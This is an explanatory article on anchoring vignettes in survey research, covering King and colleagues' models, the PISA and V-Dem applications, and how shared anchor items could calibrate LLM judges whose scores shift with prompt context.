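- A statistical model called censored ordered probit can estimate how likely each position is, given characteristics such as age and education. If it gives someone probabilities of .10, .20 and .10 for positions 2, 3 and 4, and the range is 2 to 4, the person counts as .25, .50 and .25 of a case.
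- The researcher can assign the ranges so that as many people as possible end up in the same positions. This is a worst case for a survey meant to tell people apart.

The worst case is also useful for choosing vignettes. Wand and colleagues measure how evenly respondents spread over the positions by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{2J+1} p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of respondents at position $j$. Entropy is 0 if everyone is at one position and reaches its maximum, $\ln(2J+1)$, if all positions are equally common. For a given number of vignettes, they recommend the set with the highest entropy in the worst case, because it separates people best even when the ranges are least helpful.

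One survey about freedom to express political views had 3,500 people rate six vignettes. Of these people, 233 gave all six the same rating. The researchers had ranked Kay, who publishes criticism of the government in newspapers, as freer than Michael, who voices his opinions openly although he knows that criticism is frowned upon. Only 24% of respondents agreed, while 32% rated Michael as freer and 44% rated them equal. Among the 3,267 people who used at least two different ratings, 773 never reversed the researchers' ranking. That number rose to 1,246 when these two vignettes and another troublesome pair were swapped in the ranking. The better fit doesn't show that respondents agreed on the level of freedom in each story.

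Using more vignettes creates more positions but also more chances for ties and reversals. Using the best three vignettes instead of four reduced the number of people with a range of positions, rather than a single one, from 1,013 to 532, while worst-case entropy fell only from 1.902 to 1.845. The choice of vignettes also affected how much the treatment of ranges mattered. When Wand and colleagues compared East Asia with Oceania using all six vignettes, the four ways of treating ranges produced visibly different distributions. With three vignettes, the distributions were nearly the same, except for one peak in the worst case.

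The spacing of the vignettes therefore matters more than their number. A vignette that everyone rates far above or below themselves, such as the guide's example of a person who can run 500 miles in a day, adds almost nothing. King and colleagues typically used five to seven vignettes but found that two or three well-chosen ones provided much of the benefit.

### Why two vignettes can correct more than severity

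King and colleagues' other method is a statistical model that estimates the thresholds themselves. They explain the idea with a simplified version that has continuous ratings and no random error. Each respondent turns levels into ratings along a straight line, with a personal starting point $a_i$ and a personal slope $b_i$:

$$y_i = a_i + b_i\mu_i, \qquad z_{i1} = a_i + b_i\theta_1, \qquad z_{i2} = a_i + b_i\theta_2$$

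Here $\mu_i$ is the respondent's actual level, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the levels of the two vignettes. The units are arbitrary, so we can set $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$. Then $z_{i1} = a_i$ and $z_{i2} - z_{i1} = b_i$, which gives

$$\mu_i = \frac{y_i - z_{i1}}{z_{i2} - z_{i1}}$$

Someone who rates the vignettes 2 and 4 and themselves 3 has a level of 0.5, halfway between the vignettes. Someone who rates the vignettes 3 and 4 and themselves 3.5 has the same level, even though they rate the first vignette higher and use a narrower part of the scale. Two vignettes can therefore correct for scale compression as well as severity. If a respondent gives both vignettes the same rating, the level can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the difference between those ratings.

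### The model with varying thresholds

Real answers fall into a few categories and contain random error. The usual model for such data is ordered probit, in which a person perceives their own level with normally distributed error and picks a category according to where the perceived level falls between fixed thresholds. King and colleagues let the thresholds vary between respondents. For a single self-rating question, the part of their model that describes people's own levels is

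$$\mu_i = X_i\beta, \qquad Y_i^* \sim N(\mu_i, 1), \qquad y_i = k \ \text{ if } \ \tau_i^{k-1} \le Y_i^* < \tau_i^k$$

The actual level $\mu_i$ depends on characteristics $X_i$, such as country, age and education, through the coefficients $\beta$. $Y_i^*$ is the perceived level, and $\tau_i^k$ is the threshold between categories $k$ and $k+1$ for respondent $i$. (With several questions about the same property, the model also includes a random term for differences in level that $X_i$ does not capture.)

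The thresholds depend on characteristics $V_i$, which can be the same as those in $X_i$:

$$\tau_i^1 = \gamma^1 V_i, \qquad \tau_i^k = \tau_i^{k-1} + e^{\gamma^k V_i} \quad (k \ge 2)$$

The exponential is always positive, so each threshold is higher than the one before. The coefficients $\gamma$ describe how scale use differs between groups, for example whether people in one country require more say before they call it "some say".

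Vignette ratings follow the same pattern. Respondent $\ell$ perceives vignette $j$ with error and chooses a category:

$$Z_{\ell j}^* \sim N(\theta_j, \sigma^2), \qquad z_{\ell j} = k \ \text{ if } \ \tau_\ell^{k-1} \le Z_{\ell j}^* < \tau_\ell^k$$

The vignette's level $\theta_j$ has no subscript for the respondent because, under vignette equivalence, it is the same for everyone. The thresholds for vignettes and self-ratings use the same $\gamma$ because, under response consistency, each respondent uses the scale the same way for both.

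The need for vignettes becomes clear from the probability of a self-rating of $k$ or lower, which is

$$P(y_i \le k) = \Phi(\tau_i^k - \mu_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the difference between threshold and level enters the formula. If people in one country have levels 1 unit higher and thresholds 1 unit higher, their self-ratings will look just like everyone else's. Ordinary ordered probit gives everyone the same thresholds, so it attributes every difference in self-ratings to a difference in level. Letting the thresholds vary without adding vignettes doesn't help, because the estimates would then depend almost entirely on the exact mathematical form of the threshold equation.

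For vignettes, the corresponding probability is

$$P(z_{\ell j} \le k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_\ell^k - \theta_j}{\sigma}\right)$$

Vignette ratings do not depend on the respondent's own level. Since $\theta_j$ is the same for everyone, systematic differences in how groups rate Moses reflect differences in their thresholds. Given the thresholds, the self-ratings show the respondents' levels, although the model estimates everything together.

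King and colleagues tested the vignette model on 1,000 simulated datasets in which one country had both higher levels and higher thresholds. Ordered probit found no difference between the countries, while the vignette model recovered the true difference. The simulation built in the vignette model's assumptions, so the result shows only that the estimation works when those assumptions are true.

This model can require fewer questions per respondent than the recode, because the people who rate the vignettes need not be the people who rate themselves, as long as both samples come from the same population. A survey could give each of four vignettes to a quarter of its respondents, adding about one question per person. But the researcher must know which characteristics predict scale use, because two people with the same $V_i$ get the same thresholds even if they use the scale differently. Nationality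 alone may be too crude. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) applied vignettes in Qatar, whose citizens are unusually homogeneous, and found that scale use still varied with age, sex, education and social class.

### China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried both methods on the political efficacy question in 2002, with 430 respondents from two Chinese provinces and 551 from three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office in an election that international observers considered free and fair. Nothing similar had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government.

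Ordinary ordered probit, controlling for age, sex and education, put China 0.670 units above Mexico (standard error 0.082), where one unit is the standard deviation of the perception error. The vignette model put Mexico higher, with a coefficient for China of −0.364 (standard error 0.090). Differences in thresholds explain the reversal. The threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.059 units lower in China, so Chinese respondents needed much less influence before they would say they had a little. The coefficient for education was 0.020 in both models, which suggests that the correction changed the country comparison without changing everything else.

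The recode also reversed the order of the countries. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, who cannot vote. The vignettes gave only an upper limit on these respondents' say, so King and colleagues suggest adding vignettes at the extremes of the scale.

The study shows that correcting for scale use can reverse a conclusion about two countries, but it is weaker evidence that the corrected figure is accurate. Nobody had measured political efficacy independently, so the researchers could only check whether the direction of the corrected difference matched what they knew about the two political systems. The recode and the model used the same ratings and depended on the same two assumptions, so their agreement doesn't test those assumptions. The model estimated the five vignettes' levels in the intended order, from 1.284 for Alison to 0.621 for Moses,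 but this could happen even if people in the two countries understood some of the vignettes differently. For instance, an opposition candidate on the verge of winning might mean less to someone who has never seen a contested election.

### Checking against an eye chart

Eyesight allows a better test, because researchers can measure it without asking for an opinion. King and colleagues used surveys that asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across a road. A random half rated eight vignettes about other people's vision, and a random half took a standard eye test, in which they said which way each letter E was facing.

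An eye test score of 10 means the respondent sees at 6 metres what a person with normal vision sees at 10 metres. Higher numbers mean worse vision in all three columns, but the two statistical models use a different unit from the eye test.

| | Eye test (metres) | Ordered probit | Vignette model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 8.006 | 0.660 | 0.286 |
| China | 10.780 | 0.673 | 0.749 |
| Slovakia minus China (standard error) | −2.774 (0.452) | −0.013 (0.053) | −0.463 (0.053) |

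The eye test showed that the Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision than the Slovaks. Ordered probit estimated practically no difference, because the Slovaks held their own eyesight to a higher standard and so reported more difficulty than Chinese respondents with equally good vision. The vignette model, like the eye test, showed worse vision among the Chinese respondents.

This is the strongest evidence in the original study, since the eye test does not depend on how people use a rating scale. However, it compares only two national averages. Because the eye test and the ratings use different units, the comparison cannot show whether the correction removed all of the bias, part of it, or slightly too much. The averages also do not show whether the corrected scores rank individuals more accurately. Vision is easier to describe unambiguously than political influence, so the correction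 may work less well for vaguer properties. King and colleagues add that physical tests also have errors, and that in some of their preliminary work on other outcomes, the tests were less accurate than uncorrected self-ratings.

### Students in 64 education systems

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world, tried vignettes on a much larger scale in 2012. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) analysed the answers of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. The students rated their own teachers on support and classroom management, with three vignettes for each. The most supportive fictional teacher sets maths homework every other day and always returns the answers before exams, while the least supportive sets it once a week and never returns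 the answers in time.

About a quarter of the students put at least two of the support vignettes in the wrong order, with rates from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. The overall rate for the classroom management vignettes was about 17%. Students who made these reversals scored lower in maths, by an average of 27 points for support and 37 for classroom management. Some may have answered carelessly or found the text hard to follow, but the vignettes also had flaws. As He and colleagues point out, the support vignettes were mostly about homework, which the questions about students' own teachers hardly addressed.

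He and colleagues recoded the students' answers and tested whether they had become more comparable. The strictest requirement, scalar invariance, is that students who perceive the same level of support give the same answers on average wherever they live. Without it, comparing national averages is unsafe. The recoded scales failed this test when the statistical model treated answers as continuous numbers. When it treated them as ordered categories, one index of fit for teacher support, where 1 is perfect, rose from .975 to between .985 and .993. On another index, where lower is better, the raw answers scored .097 and the recoded ones .081 to .107, all above the usual limit of .08. These mixed results support a more modest claim than the strong evidence of improved comparability that He and colleagues report, especially since researchers have not settled the proper limits for categorical models.

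Recoding with two vignettes changed the rankings for teacher support considerably. Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia had the highest raw scores. After recoding, the top five were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan. The vignettes may have corrected for a tendency towards modest answers in Asia, according to He and colleagues.

They also examined predictive validity, meaning how well the scores predict outcomes they should predict. With two vignettes, the standardised coefficient linking teacher support to maths achievement rose from −.020 to .100, and the one for classroom management from .047 to .114. Both changes are in the direction that theories of teaching predict. In other PISA analyses, vignettes had similarly changed country-level correlations between students' attitudes and achievement from negative to positive.

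However, a higher correlation with achievement does not prove that the corrected scores measure teaching better. *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports* (von Davier, Shin and colleagues, 2017) showed that vignette scoring can raise correlations and reliability estimates even when the original answers are independent random numbers. A corrected score depends on the vignette ratings as well as the self-rating, so it can correlate with anything related to how students rate vignettes, which in PISA includes maths ability. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* found that, across twelve scales, the corrected answers produced a different set of underlying dimensions from the original ones, so the correction may have changed what the scales measured.

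The treatment of reversals could have added to the problem. When a student's position was a range, He and colleagues used the highest possible value. High values appear to have meant less support, since they later reversed the final scores. Students who had reversed the vignettes, and who tended to be weaker at maths, would then have received lower support scores than their answers required. This would create a positive link between support and achievement even if none existed. Maths scores therefore cannot do what the eye test did for vision. They do not measure teacher support, and nobody knows how strongly the two should be related.

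## What can shared anchor items identify when the raters are LLM judges?

When the vignette method is applied to LLM judges, the judge replaces the respondent, and its score for a target output replaces the self-rating. The vignettes become anchor items, which every judge scores with the same prompt and rubric it uses for targets. If judge A has graded only one team's chatbot and judge B only another's, an evaluator can still place each target relative to the anchors, because both judges have scored them.

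Survey respondents rate themselves and then the strangers described in the anchor items, and may hold themselves to a different standard. LLM judges avoid this problem because they rate someone else's work both times, but they may still treat an anchor item differently if it doesn't look like a real output.

A survey respondent answers each question once, so King and colleagues had to assume that people with the same characteristics, such as age and education, share the same thresholds. An LLM judge can score hundreds of anchors several times each, which gives the evaluator enough data to estimate that judge's own thresholds.

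Item order also matters less for LLM judges. Survey researchers ask for the self-rating first because vignettes can influence it, but a judge that receives each item in a separate call doesn't see the previous one, as long as the software carries nothing over between calls. Kapetanovic and colleagues found lower scores when the prompt included revision details with an earlier score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses this sensitivity by putting a scored example into the prompt to steady the judge's scale. That may improve the scores, but a new prompt makes a new judge, so the evaluator would have to measure its use of the scale from scratch.

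### Experts who rate countries

The closest human parallel is the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), in which experts rate countries' political institutions year by year. For example, they rate citizens' freedom from political killings on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). About five experts rate each case, and most experts rate only one country. If one country's experts are stricter than another's, the difference in their ratings reflects both that strictness and any real difference between the countries. Two teams that use different LLM judges have the same problem.

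*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the same form as the graded response model. Each expert has their own thresholds and a separate parameter for how closely their ratings follow a country's real level. Experts on the same country usually rate many of the same years, so they are easy to compare. To compare experts on different countries, V-Dem encourages them to rate a second country. About 600 experts (12%) have done so, but the project's tests showed that this was still not enough.

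V-Dem therefore added anchoring vignettes, starting in 2015–16 with 116 vignettes for 31 questions, which it sent to 599 experts. Each vignette describes an imaginary country, so experts on Bolivia and Nepal can rate it equally well. Pemstein and colleagues model these ratings like ratings of real countries, except for the starting assumption about each vignette's level. The model starts with the vignettes evenly spaced from −1.5 to 1.5 because the writers aimed each one at the boundary between two answer categories, where a small difference in strictness changes the rating. The model then adjusts these levels to fit the ratings.

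Real cases can also serve as anchors. About 350 experts rated several extra countries as they stood on 1 January 2012. Since 2020, V-Dem has used these ratings, like its vignettes, to estimate thresholds, without including the ratings directly in the countries' scores. The LLM equivalent would be a stored sample of real outputs that every judge scores.

V-Dem's data also show what can happen when there are too few links between raters. Models like this one usually assume that levels follow a normal distribution with mean 0. For political killings in the Netherlands, that assumption pulled most of the estimates towards the middle of the scale. The estimate even fell for 2013–14, the only period when every expert agreed that there were no such killings. Pemstein and colleagues now centre the assumption on the experts' average ratings, which amounts to assuming that experts use the scale in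 the same way until the data indicate otherwise. With few links between raters, the result therefore stays close to the uncorrected average.

### What researchers have fitted to LLM judges

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the full vignette model to LLM judges. The full model has shared anchors of unknown level, separate thresholds for each judge and different targets for different judges. Several studies have used parts of it.

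Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, come closest. They tested whether a judge rates an answer differently after seeing what other AI agents said about the question. Their anchors were a known correct answer and a known wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions, which they placed at +1.5 and −1.5 on the quality scale. In their model, judge $j$'s rating of an answer with quality $\theta$ depends on where $\alpha_j(\theta - \beta_j)$ falls among cutpoints $\kappa_k$ that all judges share. Setting the two equal gives the judge's thresholds on the quality scale:

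$$\theta = \beta_j + \frac{\kappa_k}{\alpha_j}$$

Each judge's thresholds are thus a shifted and stretched copy of one common pattern. This allows for judges who are more severe or who compress the scale evenly, but not for a judge whose "4" covers an unusually wide range of quality. King and colleagues' model would allow for such a judge, because it lets the gaps between thresholds vary separately.

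Other studies give each judge its own thresholds but use no anchors. In Ahn's model, every judge rates every item, so all the items link the judges. The model still needs a fixed unit and zero point. Choi and colleagues explain, for a similar model, that the predictions stay the same if we replace every quality $\theta$ with $a\theta + c$, every threshold $\beta$ with $a\beta + c$, and every $\alpha$ with $\alpha/a$. Both studies fix the unit and zero point by assuming that quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

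That assumption is harmless when all the judges score the same outputs. But if judge A scored only one chatbot and judge B only another, each judge's thresholds would absorb the average quality of its chatbot, and both chatbots would come out near 0 however much they differed. Anchor items prevent this because both judges score them.

A third approach uses anchors whose level is already known. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the social media comments at their human-scale values while estimating each LLM's severity. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts the human score as $\alpha + \beta \times$ the judge's score, using items that people have already rated. Such methods put a judge on the human scale, but they require human ratings, which cost money. The vignette method works without them if all the judges see the same quality in each anchor.

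### A judge with a straight-line scale

The simplest version applies the straight-line survey model to judges. King and colleagues describe a precedent in Aldrich and McKelvey's model, which assumed that voters perceive candidates' positions without bias but report them with a linear distortion. Judge $j$ gives an output of quality $q$ a score of $a_j + b_j q$, where $a_j$ reflects how lenient the judge is and $b_j$ how far it spreads its scores. With the low anchor's quality set at 0 and the high anchor's at 1, a target's quality follows from the judge's scores for the low anchor ($L_j$), the high anchor ($H_j$) and the target ($T_j$):

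$$q = \frac{T_j - L_j}{H_j - L_j}$$

Suppose two judges score three anchors and one target each:

| | Low anchor | Middle anchor | High anchor | Target | Adjusted quality | Position among anchors (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 5 | 7 | X: 6 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Judge B | 5 | 7 | 9 | Y: 7 | 0.50 | 4 |

Y's raw score is one point higher than X's, but B gives every anchor two points more than A does, so B's 7 corresponds to a 5 from A. The formula gives $(6-3)/(7-3) = 0.75$ for X and $(7-5)/(9-5) = 0.50$ for Y, which puts X ahead. The recode from survey research gives the same order without assuming linearity. X falls between the middle and high anchors (position 5), while Y ties with the middle one (position 4).

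The adjusted values are relative to the anchors. An output better than the high anchor scores above 1, and 0.75 can count as a pass only after someone decides how good an output must be to pass and where that standard lies between the anchors. The formula also leaves each judge's ranking of its own targets unchanged. Similarly, Zhang and Yang point out that if a new judge version reverses the order of some outputs, no single conversion of the whole scale can restore it.

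A straight line always fits two anchors exactly, so the third anchor is the first that can test the fit. Here both judges place the middle anchor at 0.5. If B had given it an 8, its adjusted value would have been 0.75, and the evaluator would know that something was wrong. But the scores would look the same whether B had a curved scale or actually judged the anchor more favorably than A did.

### Two failures that produce the same scores

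Now suppose that Y's true quality is 0.75, the same as X's. The anchors imply that B's scale is $5 + 4q$, so B should have given Y an 8, not a 7. A failure of either vignette assumption could explain the discrepancy.

Response consistency fails if B is one point harsher on real outputs than on anchors. B then scores anchors as $5 + 4q$ but real outputs as $4 + 4q$, so Y gets $4 + 4 \times 0.75 = 7$.

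Vignette equivalence fails if B overestimates every anchor's quality by 0.25. B then scores everything as $4 + 4q$, but uses $q$ values of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for the anchors instead of 0, 0.5 and 1. The anchors get 5, 7 and 9, while Y, whose quality B estimates correctly, gets 7.

| Explanation | B's scale for anchors | B's scale for targets | Anchor qualities as B perceives them | True quality of Y | B's anchor scores | Y's score |
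|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | $5+4q$ | $5+4q$ | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |
| B is harsher on targets | $5+4q$ | $4+4q$ | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |
| B overestimates anchors | $4+4q$ | $4+4q$ | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.75 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |

To derive the error in general, let $c$ be the number of points that a judge adds to targets but not to anchors. Let $d_A$ and $d_T$ be the amounts by which it overestimates the quality of anchors and targets. The scores are then

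$$L = a + b\,d_A, \qquad H = a + b(1 + d_A), \qquad T = a + c + b(q + d_T)$$

and the formula for adjusted quality gives

$$\frac{T - L}{H - L} = q + \frac{c}{b} + d_T - d_A$$

In the first failure, $c = -1$ and $b = 4$, so the error is −0.25. In the second, $d_A = 0.25$ and the error is again −0.25. Since the true quality $q$ is also unknown, we can't tell from the scores whether there is an error or how large it is. Scoring more targets, repeating the gradings or adding anchors with the same problem doesn't help. V-Dem rewrites vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, which is useful, but this can't detect a rater who overestimates all the vignettes equally, because that rater still ranks them correctly.

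If a judge overestimates anchors and targets by the same amount, $d_T - d_A$ is zero and the error disappears. For example, if B's scale is $4 + 4q$ and it overestimates everything by 0.25, the anchors still get 5, 7 and 9. B now takes Y's quality to be 1.0 and gives it an 8, which the formula correctly converts to 0.75. Overestimating everything equally has the same effect on scores as being lenient, so the anchors correct for both.

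Errors that all the judges share also don't affect comparisons between judges. If A and B both overrate the anchors by 0.25, X and Y each lose 0.25, so the difference between them stays correct. The absolute values are still wrong, which matters for a pass mark. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that methods using an external reference usually assume that its errors are unrelated to the judges' shared errors. If the people who built the reference have the same biases as the judges, the result is wrong and the method doesn't reveal the error. The paper proposes a way to estimate the overlap, but every real panel of judges it tried failed the preliminary test of the model.

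An evaluator could detect B's error with an ordinary target output whose quality is known from another source. If the output's quality is 0.75 and B gives it a 7, the adjusted value of 0.50 is too low. The evaluator can then correct for the error but can't identify its cause, because either failure would produce a 7.

To find the cause, the evaluator could disguise the anchors as real outputs. If their scores fell to 4, 6 and 8, B had been scoring them more leniently because they were anchors, and keeping the disguise would fix the problem. If they stayed at 5, 7 and 9, the likelier explanation is that B rates their content higher, and the evaluator should replace them. The test depends on a disguise that hides which outputs are anchors without changing their quality.

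A judge can also spread its scores differently for anchors and targets, and then the error depends on the target's quality. Guerra and colleagues measured such a difference when they checked their anchors. The judges saw the correct answer when rating the anchors for the main analysis, but not when rating the targets. With the answer visible, four open-weight judges gave the correct anchors an average of 4.90 out of 5 and the wrong ones 1.60. Without it, the averages were 3.91 and 2.32.

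Putting these averages into the straight-line formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Under the targets' conditions, a correct answer would get an adjusted value of $(3.91 - 1.60)/3.30 = 0.70$ instead of 1, and a wrong answer would get 0.22 instead of 0, so more than half of the real difference would disappear. Guerra and colleagues used an ordinal model, so their estimates would not shrink by exactly this amount, and their main finding concerns how each judge's rating of the same answer changes. Showing judges the correct answer helps them agree on how good the anchors are, but it also makes the anchors less like the targets.

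### Whole-number scores, noise and range

Most judges give whole numbers. If B rounds to the nearest one, a 7 could be anything from 6.5 to 7.5 before rounding. Y's adjusted quality could then be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.625, even if the anchors' scores needed no rounding. For a compressed judge with $b = 1$, a single score can cover a range of quality as wide as the distance between the low and high anchors.

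Threshold models suit whole-number scores better than a straight line, but they can't separate the two failures either. In King and colleagues' model, the chance that an anchor of quality $\theta$ gets a score of $k$ or lower depends on $\tau_k - \theta$. If a judge overestimates the anchor by $d$, this becomes $\tau_k - (\theta + d)$. If the judge's thresholds for anchors are instead lower by $d$, it becomes $(\tau_k - d) - \theta$, which is equal. The recode can't separate the failures because both move Y from position 5 to position 4.

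Random error in the anchor scores adds to the error in the target's score. If the errors are independent and small relative to $b$, the variance of the adjusted quality is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2 + (1-q)^2\sigma_L^2 + q^2\sigma_H^2}{b^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in one score. With errors of half a point, $b = 4$ and $q = 0.75$, the adjusted quality has a standard deviation of 0.16. If the judge scores each anchor 25 times and the evaluator averages the results, this falls only to 0.13, because most of the remaining error comes from the target's single score.

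Repeating the anchors helps much more when the evaluator wants a chatbot's average over thousands of outputs. The errors in the targets' scores then largely cancel out, but an error in an anchor's score shifts all of that judge's results in the same direction. In this example, the shift has a standard deviation of 0.10 if the judge scores each anchor once and 0.02 if it scores each 25 times. Compression increases the effect of all these errors. If $b = 1$, the judge scores each anchor once and the errors are normally distributed, it would put the low anchor above the high one about 8% of the time.

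Scoring the same anchor repeatedly can't remove a judge's consistent bias for or against it, such as a bias toward its style. Evaluators can address this by using more anchors and fitting a line through all of them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested straight-line corrections based on human-rated items and found them unreliable with fewer than about 40 items, because the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. The number an evaluator needs will depend on the judge and the task.

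The anchors must also cover the targets' range of quality. If every target is better than the high anchor, the recode puts them all in position 7. The straight-line formula still gives each one a value, but it assumes the line continues beyond the anchors, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with distance from them. On a 10-point scale, B would also reach the top score at a quality of 1.25. Chatbots keep improving, so anchors that cover today's outputs may be too low in quality for next year's.

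Guerra and colleagues' anchors are either right or wrong, but many of the answers that judges grade are partly right. A right anchor and a wrong one can show that a judge separates good answers from bad ones, but not where it draws the line between a 3 and a 4. Aiming each anchor at a boundary between categories, as V-Dem does with its vignettes, would help, particularly if the evaluation has a pass mark. The most useful anchors for a pass mark would be outputs that some judges narrowly pass and others narrowly fail.

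## Do judges score anchor items the way they score real outputs?

Response consistency is the assumption that a rater uses the same scale for anchors and targets. Survey researchers have tested it mainly by asking people to rate disguised descriptions of themselves and by comparing corrected self-ratings with a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's rating scale.

### Rating a disguised description of oneself

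Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, used the first approach with an American internet panel. Respondents rated how much difficulty they had with sleep, moving around, concentration, breathing and low mood, and answered detailed questions about each. For sleep, they reported how long they took to fall asleep, how often they woke up and how rested they felt in the morning.

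Three months later, the researchers turned each person's answers into a vignette about a fictional John with the same sleep problems, and asked that person how much difficulty John had. Respondents also rated two vignettes that did not match their own answers, which made them less likely to recognise themselves.

If people use one scale for both ratings, and the vignette captures everything that matters about their sleep, the ratings of John should have the same distribution as the earlier self-ratings. Voňková (2011), in *The Use of Subjective Survey Data*, gives the results for about 1,600 people:

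| Area of health | Rated themselves "none" (%) | Rated their own vignette "none" (%) | Correlation, self-rating with vignette | Correlation, self-rating with repeat self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 25.0 | 26.6 | .59 | .58 |
| Moving around | 57.5 | 58.6 | .51 | .62 |
| Concentration and memory | 41.2 | 30.2 | .33 | .61 |
| Breathing | 69.5 | 50.0 | .46 | .64 |
| Low mood | 39.5 | 44.8 | .53 | .59 |

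Only sleep passed the test, with no significant difference between the two distributions (p = .23). Moving around also passed among people who happened to see their own vignette before the other two, so the order of the vignettes may explain why it failed overall.

The other failures don't prove that people used a different scale for the vignettes. The memory vignette listed six facts, such as how many names the person remembers after meeting five strangers, and people know far more than that about their own memory. A vague description also makes ratings noisier. Since most respondents were healthy and no rating is better than "none", extra noise pushes ratings towards worse health. Voňková estimates that this accounts for part of the difference, though usually not all of it.

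A threshold model can't distinguish a shift in all the thresholds from a difference in perceived health, as with judge B in the earlier example. It can test the gaps between thresholds, and these showed no significant difference in any of the five areas. Voňková therefore suspects a problem with the descriptions more than a failure of response consistency. However, the gap test would miss a person who is equally harsher at every threshold, and that kind of failure would bias a comparison of averages.

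*Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2009) reported less encouraging results. It compared vignette ratings with objective measures of mobility and cognition among older people in England, and its stricter test rejected response consistency for both. A weaker test, similar to the one for gaps, rejected it for mobility but not for cognition. Voňková points out that the stricter test assumes the objective measures capture health completely, so it could also reject response consistency because the measures miss some aspect of health.

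### What an objective measure adds

An objective measure can reveal such a constant difference if it reflects the same actual levels without involving personal thresholds.

In *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (2007), Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues asked students at University College Dublin how many drinks they had on a typical day when they drank. The students also rated their own drinking on a scale from "mild" to "extreme", and used the same scale to rate a hypothetical John or Mary who has a stated number of drinks on a night out. Students may misremember how much they drink, but the meaning of the number they report doesn't depend on what they consider excessive.

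Of the students who had seven to nine drinks, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of a character who had seven to ten. Among all students, 38.7% rated the character's drinking that way. The students who had seven to nine drinks were more lenient than students overall, but about equally lenient towards themselves and the character. The two ratings differed more among students who had ten or more drinks, of whom 47.8% called their own drinking excessive or extreme and 39.9% said the same of a character who drank that much.

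Van Soest and colleagues then estimated each student's level of drinking separately from the subjective ratings and from the number of drinks. The two estimates correlated at .636 without the vignette correction and .734 with it. A stricter model, which assumed both response consistency and that the two measures reflect exactly the same thing, fitted significantly worse than models that dropped either assumption. The researchers attribute the worse fit mainly to the objective measure, because the number of drinks per occasion leaves out how often a student drinks. Using an objective measure therefore also requires an assumption, but researchers can examine it by asking what the measure omits.

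### When the judge knows more about the anchors

Response consistency can fail simply because the judge gets different information about anchors and targets. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, judges had the correct answer when scoring anchors but not when scoring targets. They gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 in 97.5% of cases when they had the correct answer to compare against, but in only 73.3% when they didn't.

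When a correct target gets a 3 because the judge wasn't sure of the facts, the statistical model counts the low rating as evidence of lower quality. The usual statistical checks don't catch this. Guerra and colleagues stress that these checks show that the computation has settled on stable estimates, but not that the estimates measure answer quality.

The rubric also changed, because judges rated each answer's consistency with the correct answer when they could see it, and how truthful and non-misleading the answer was when they couldn't. The two prompts therefore define two different judges, and the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the visible answer rather than the new rubric.

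Comparing two judges with the same mismatch doesn't necessarily cancel the error, because extra information can affect them differently. In another part of the study, judges rated the same answer with and without six other responses to the question. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six were correct and lower when all six were wrong, while Gemma-2-9B did the opposite.

Evaluators can avoid the mismatch by using the correct answer to choose the anchors but leaving it out of the judge's prompt. The judge will then make mistakes about some anchors, as it does about targets. Vignette equivalence concerns whether different judges make the same mistakes.

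### Earlier scores and scored examples

Context can have the same effect. Automated systems often revise a rejected draft and ask the judge to score the new version, sometimes with the earlier score still in the prompt. If the judge scores its anchors in fresh calls, it is scoring anchors and targets under different conditions.

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed how much this can matter by adding a revision history with a random low score to the prompt. In 192,000 attempted evaluations, eight models scored 20 fixed texts with the full history, with only a note that the text was a revision, or with neither.

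With the full history, the average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. If an evaluator calibrated GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B on anchors without any history and then used both to score revised drafts, the comparison would be off by about 0.4 points on a five-point range. The anchor scores would not reveal this error.

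The effect also varied by task, averaging −0.34 points for factual questions and −0.05 for code review. Subtracting one average shift from every score would therefore overcorrect some tasks and undercorrect others.

Evaluators also can't rely on a nearly correct earlier score to prevent this effect. On one creative-writing text, the history raised the probability that GPT-4.1 would give a 4 instead of a 5 from about 7% to nearly 100%, and that probability barely changed as the earlier score varied from 1.0 to 3.9. The study did not test earlier scores of 4 or more.

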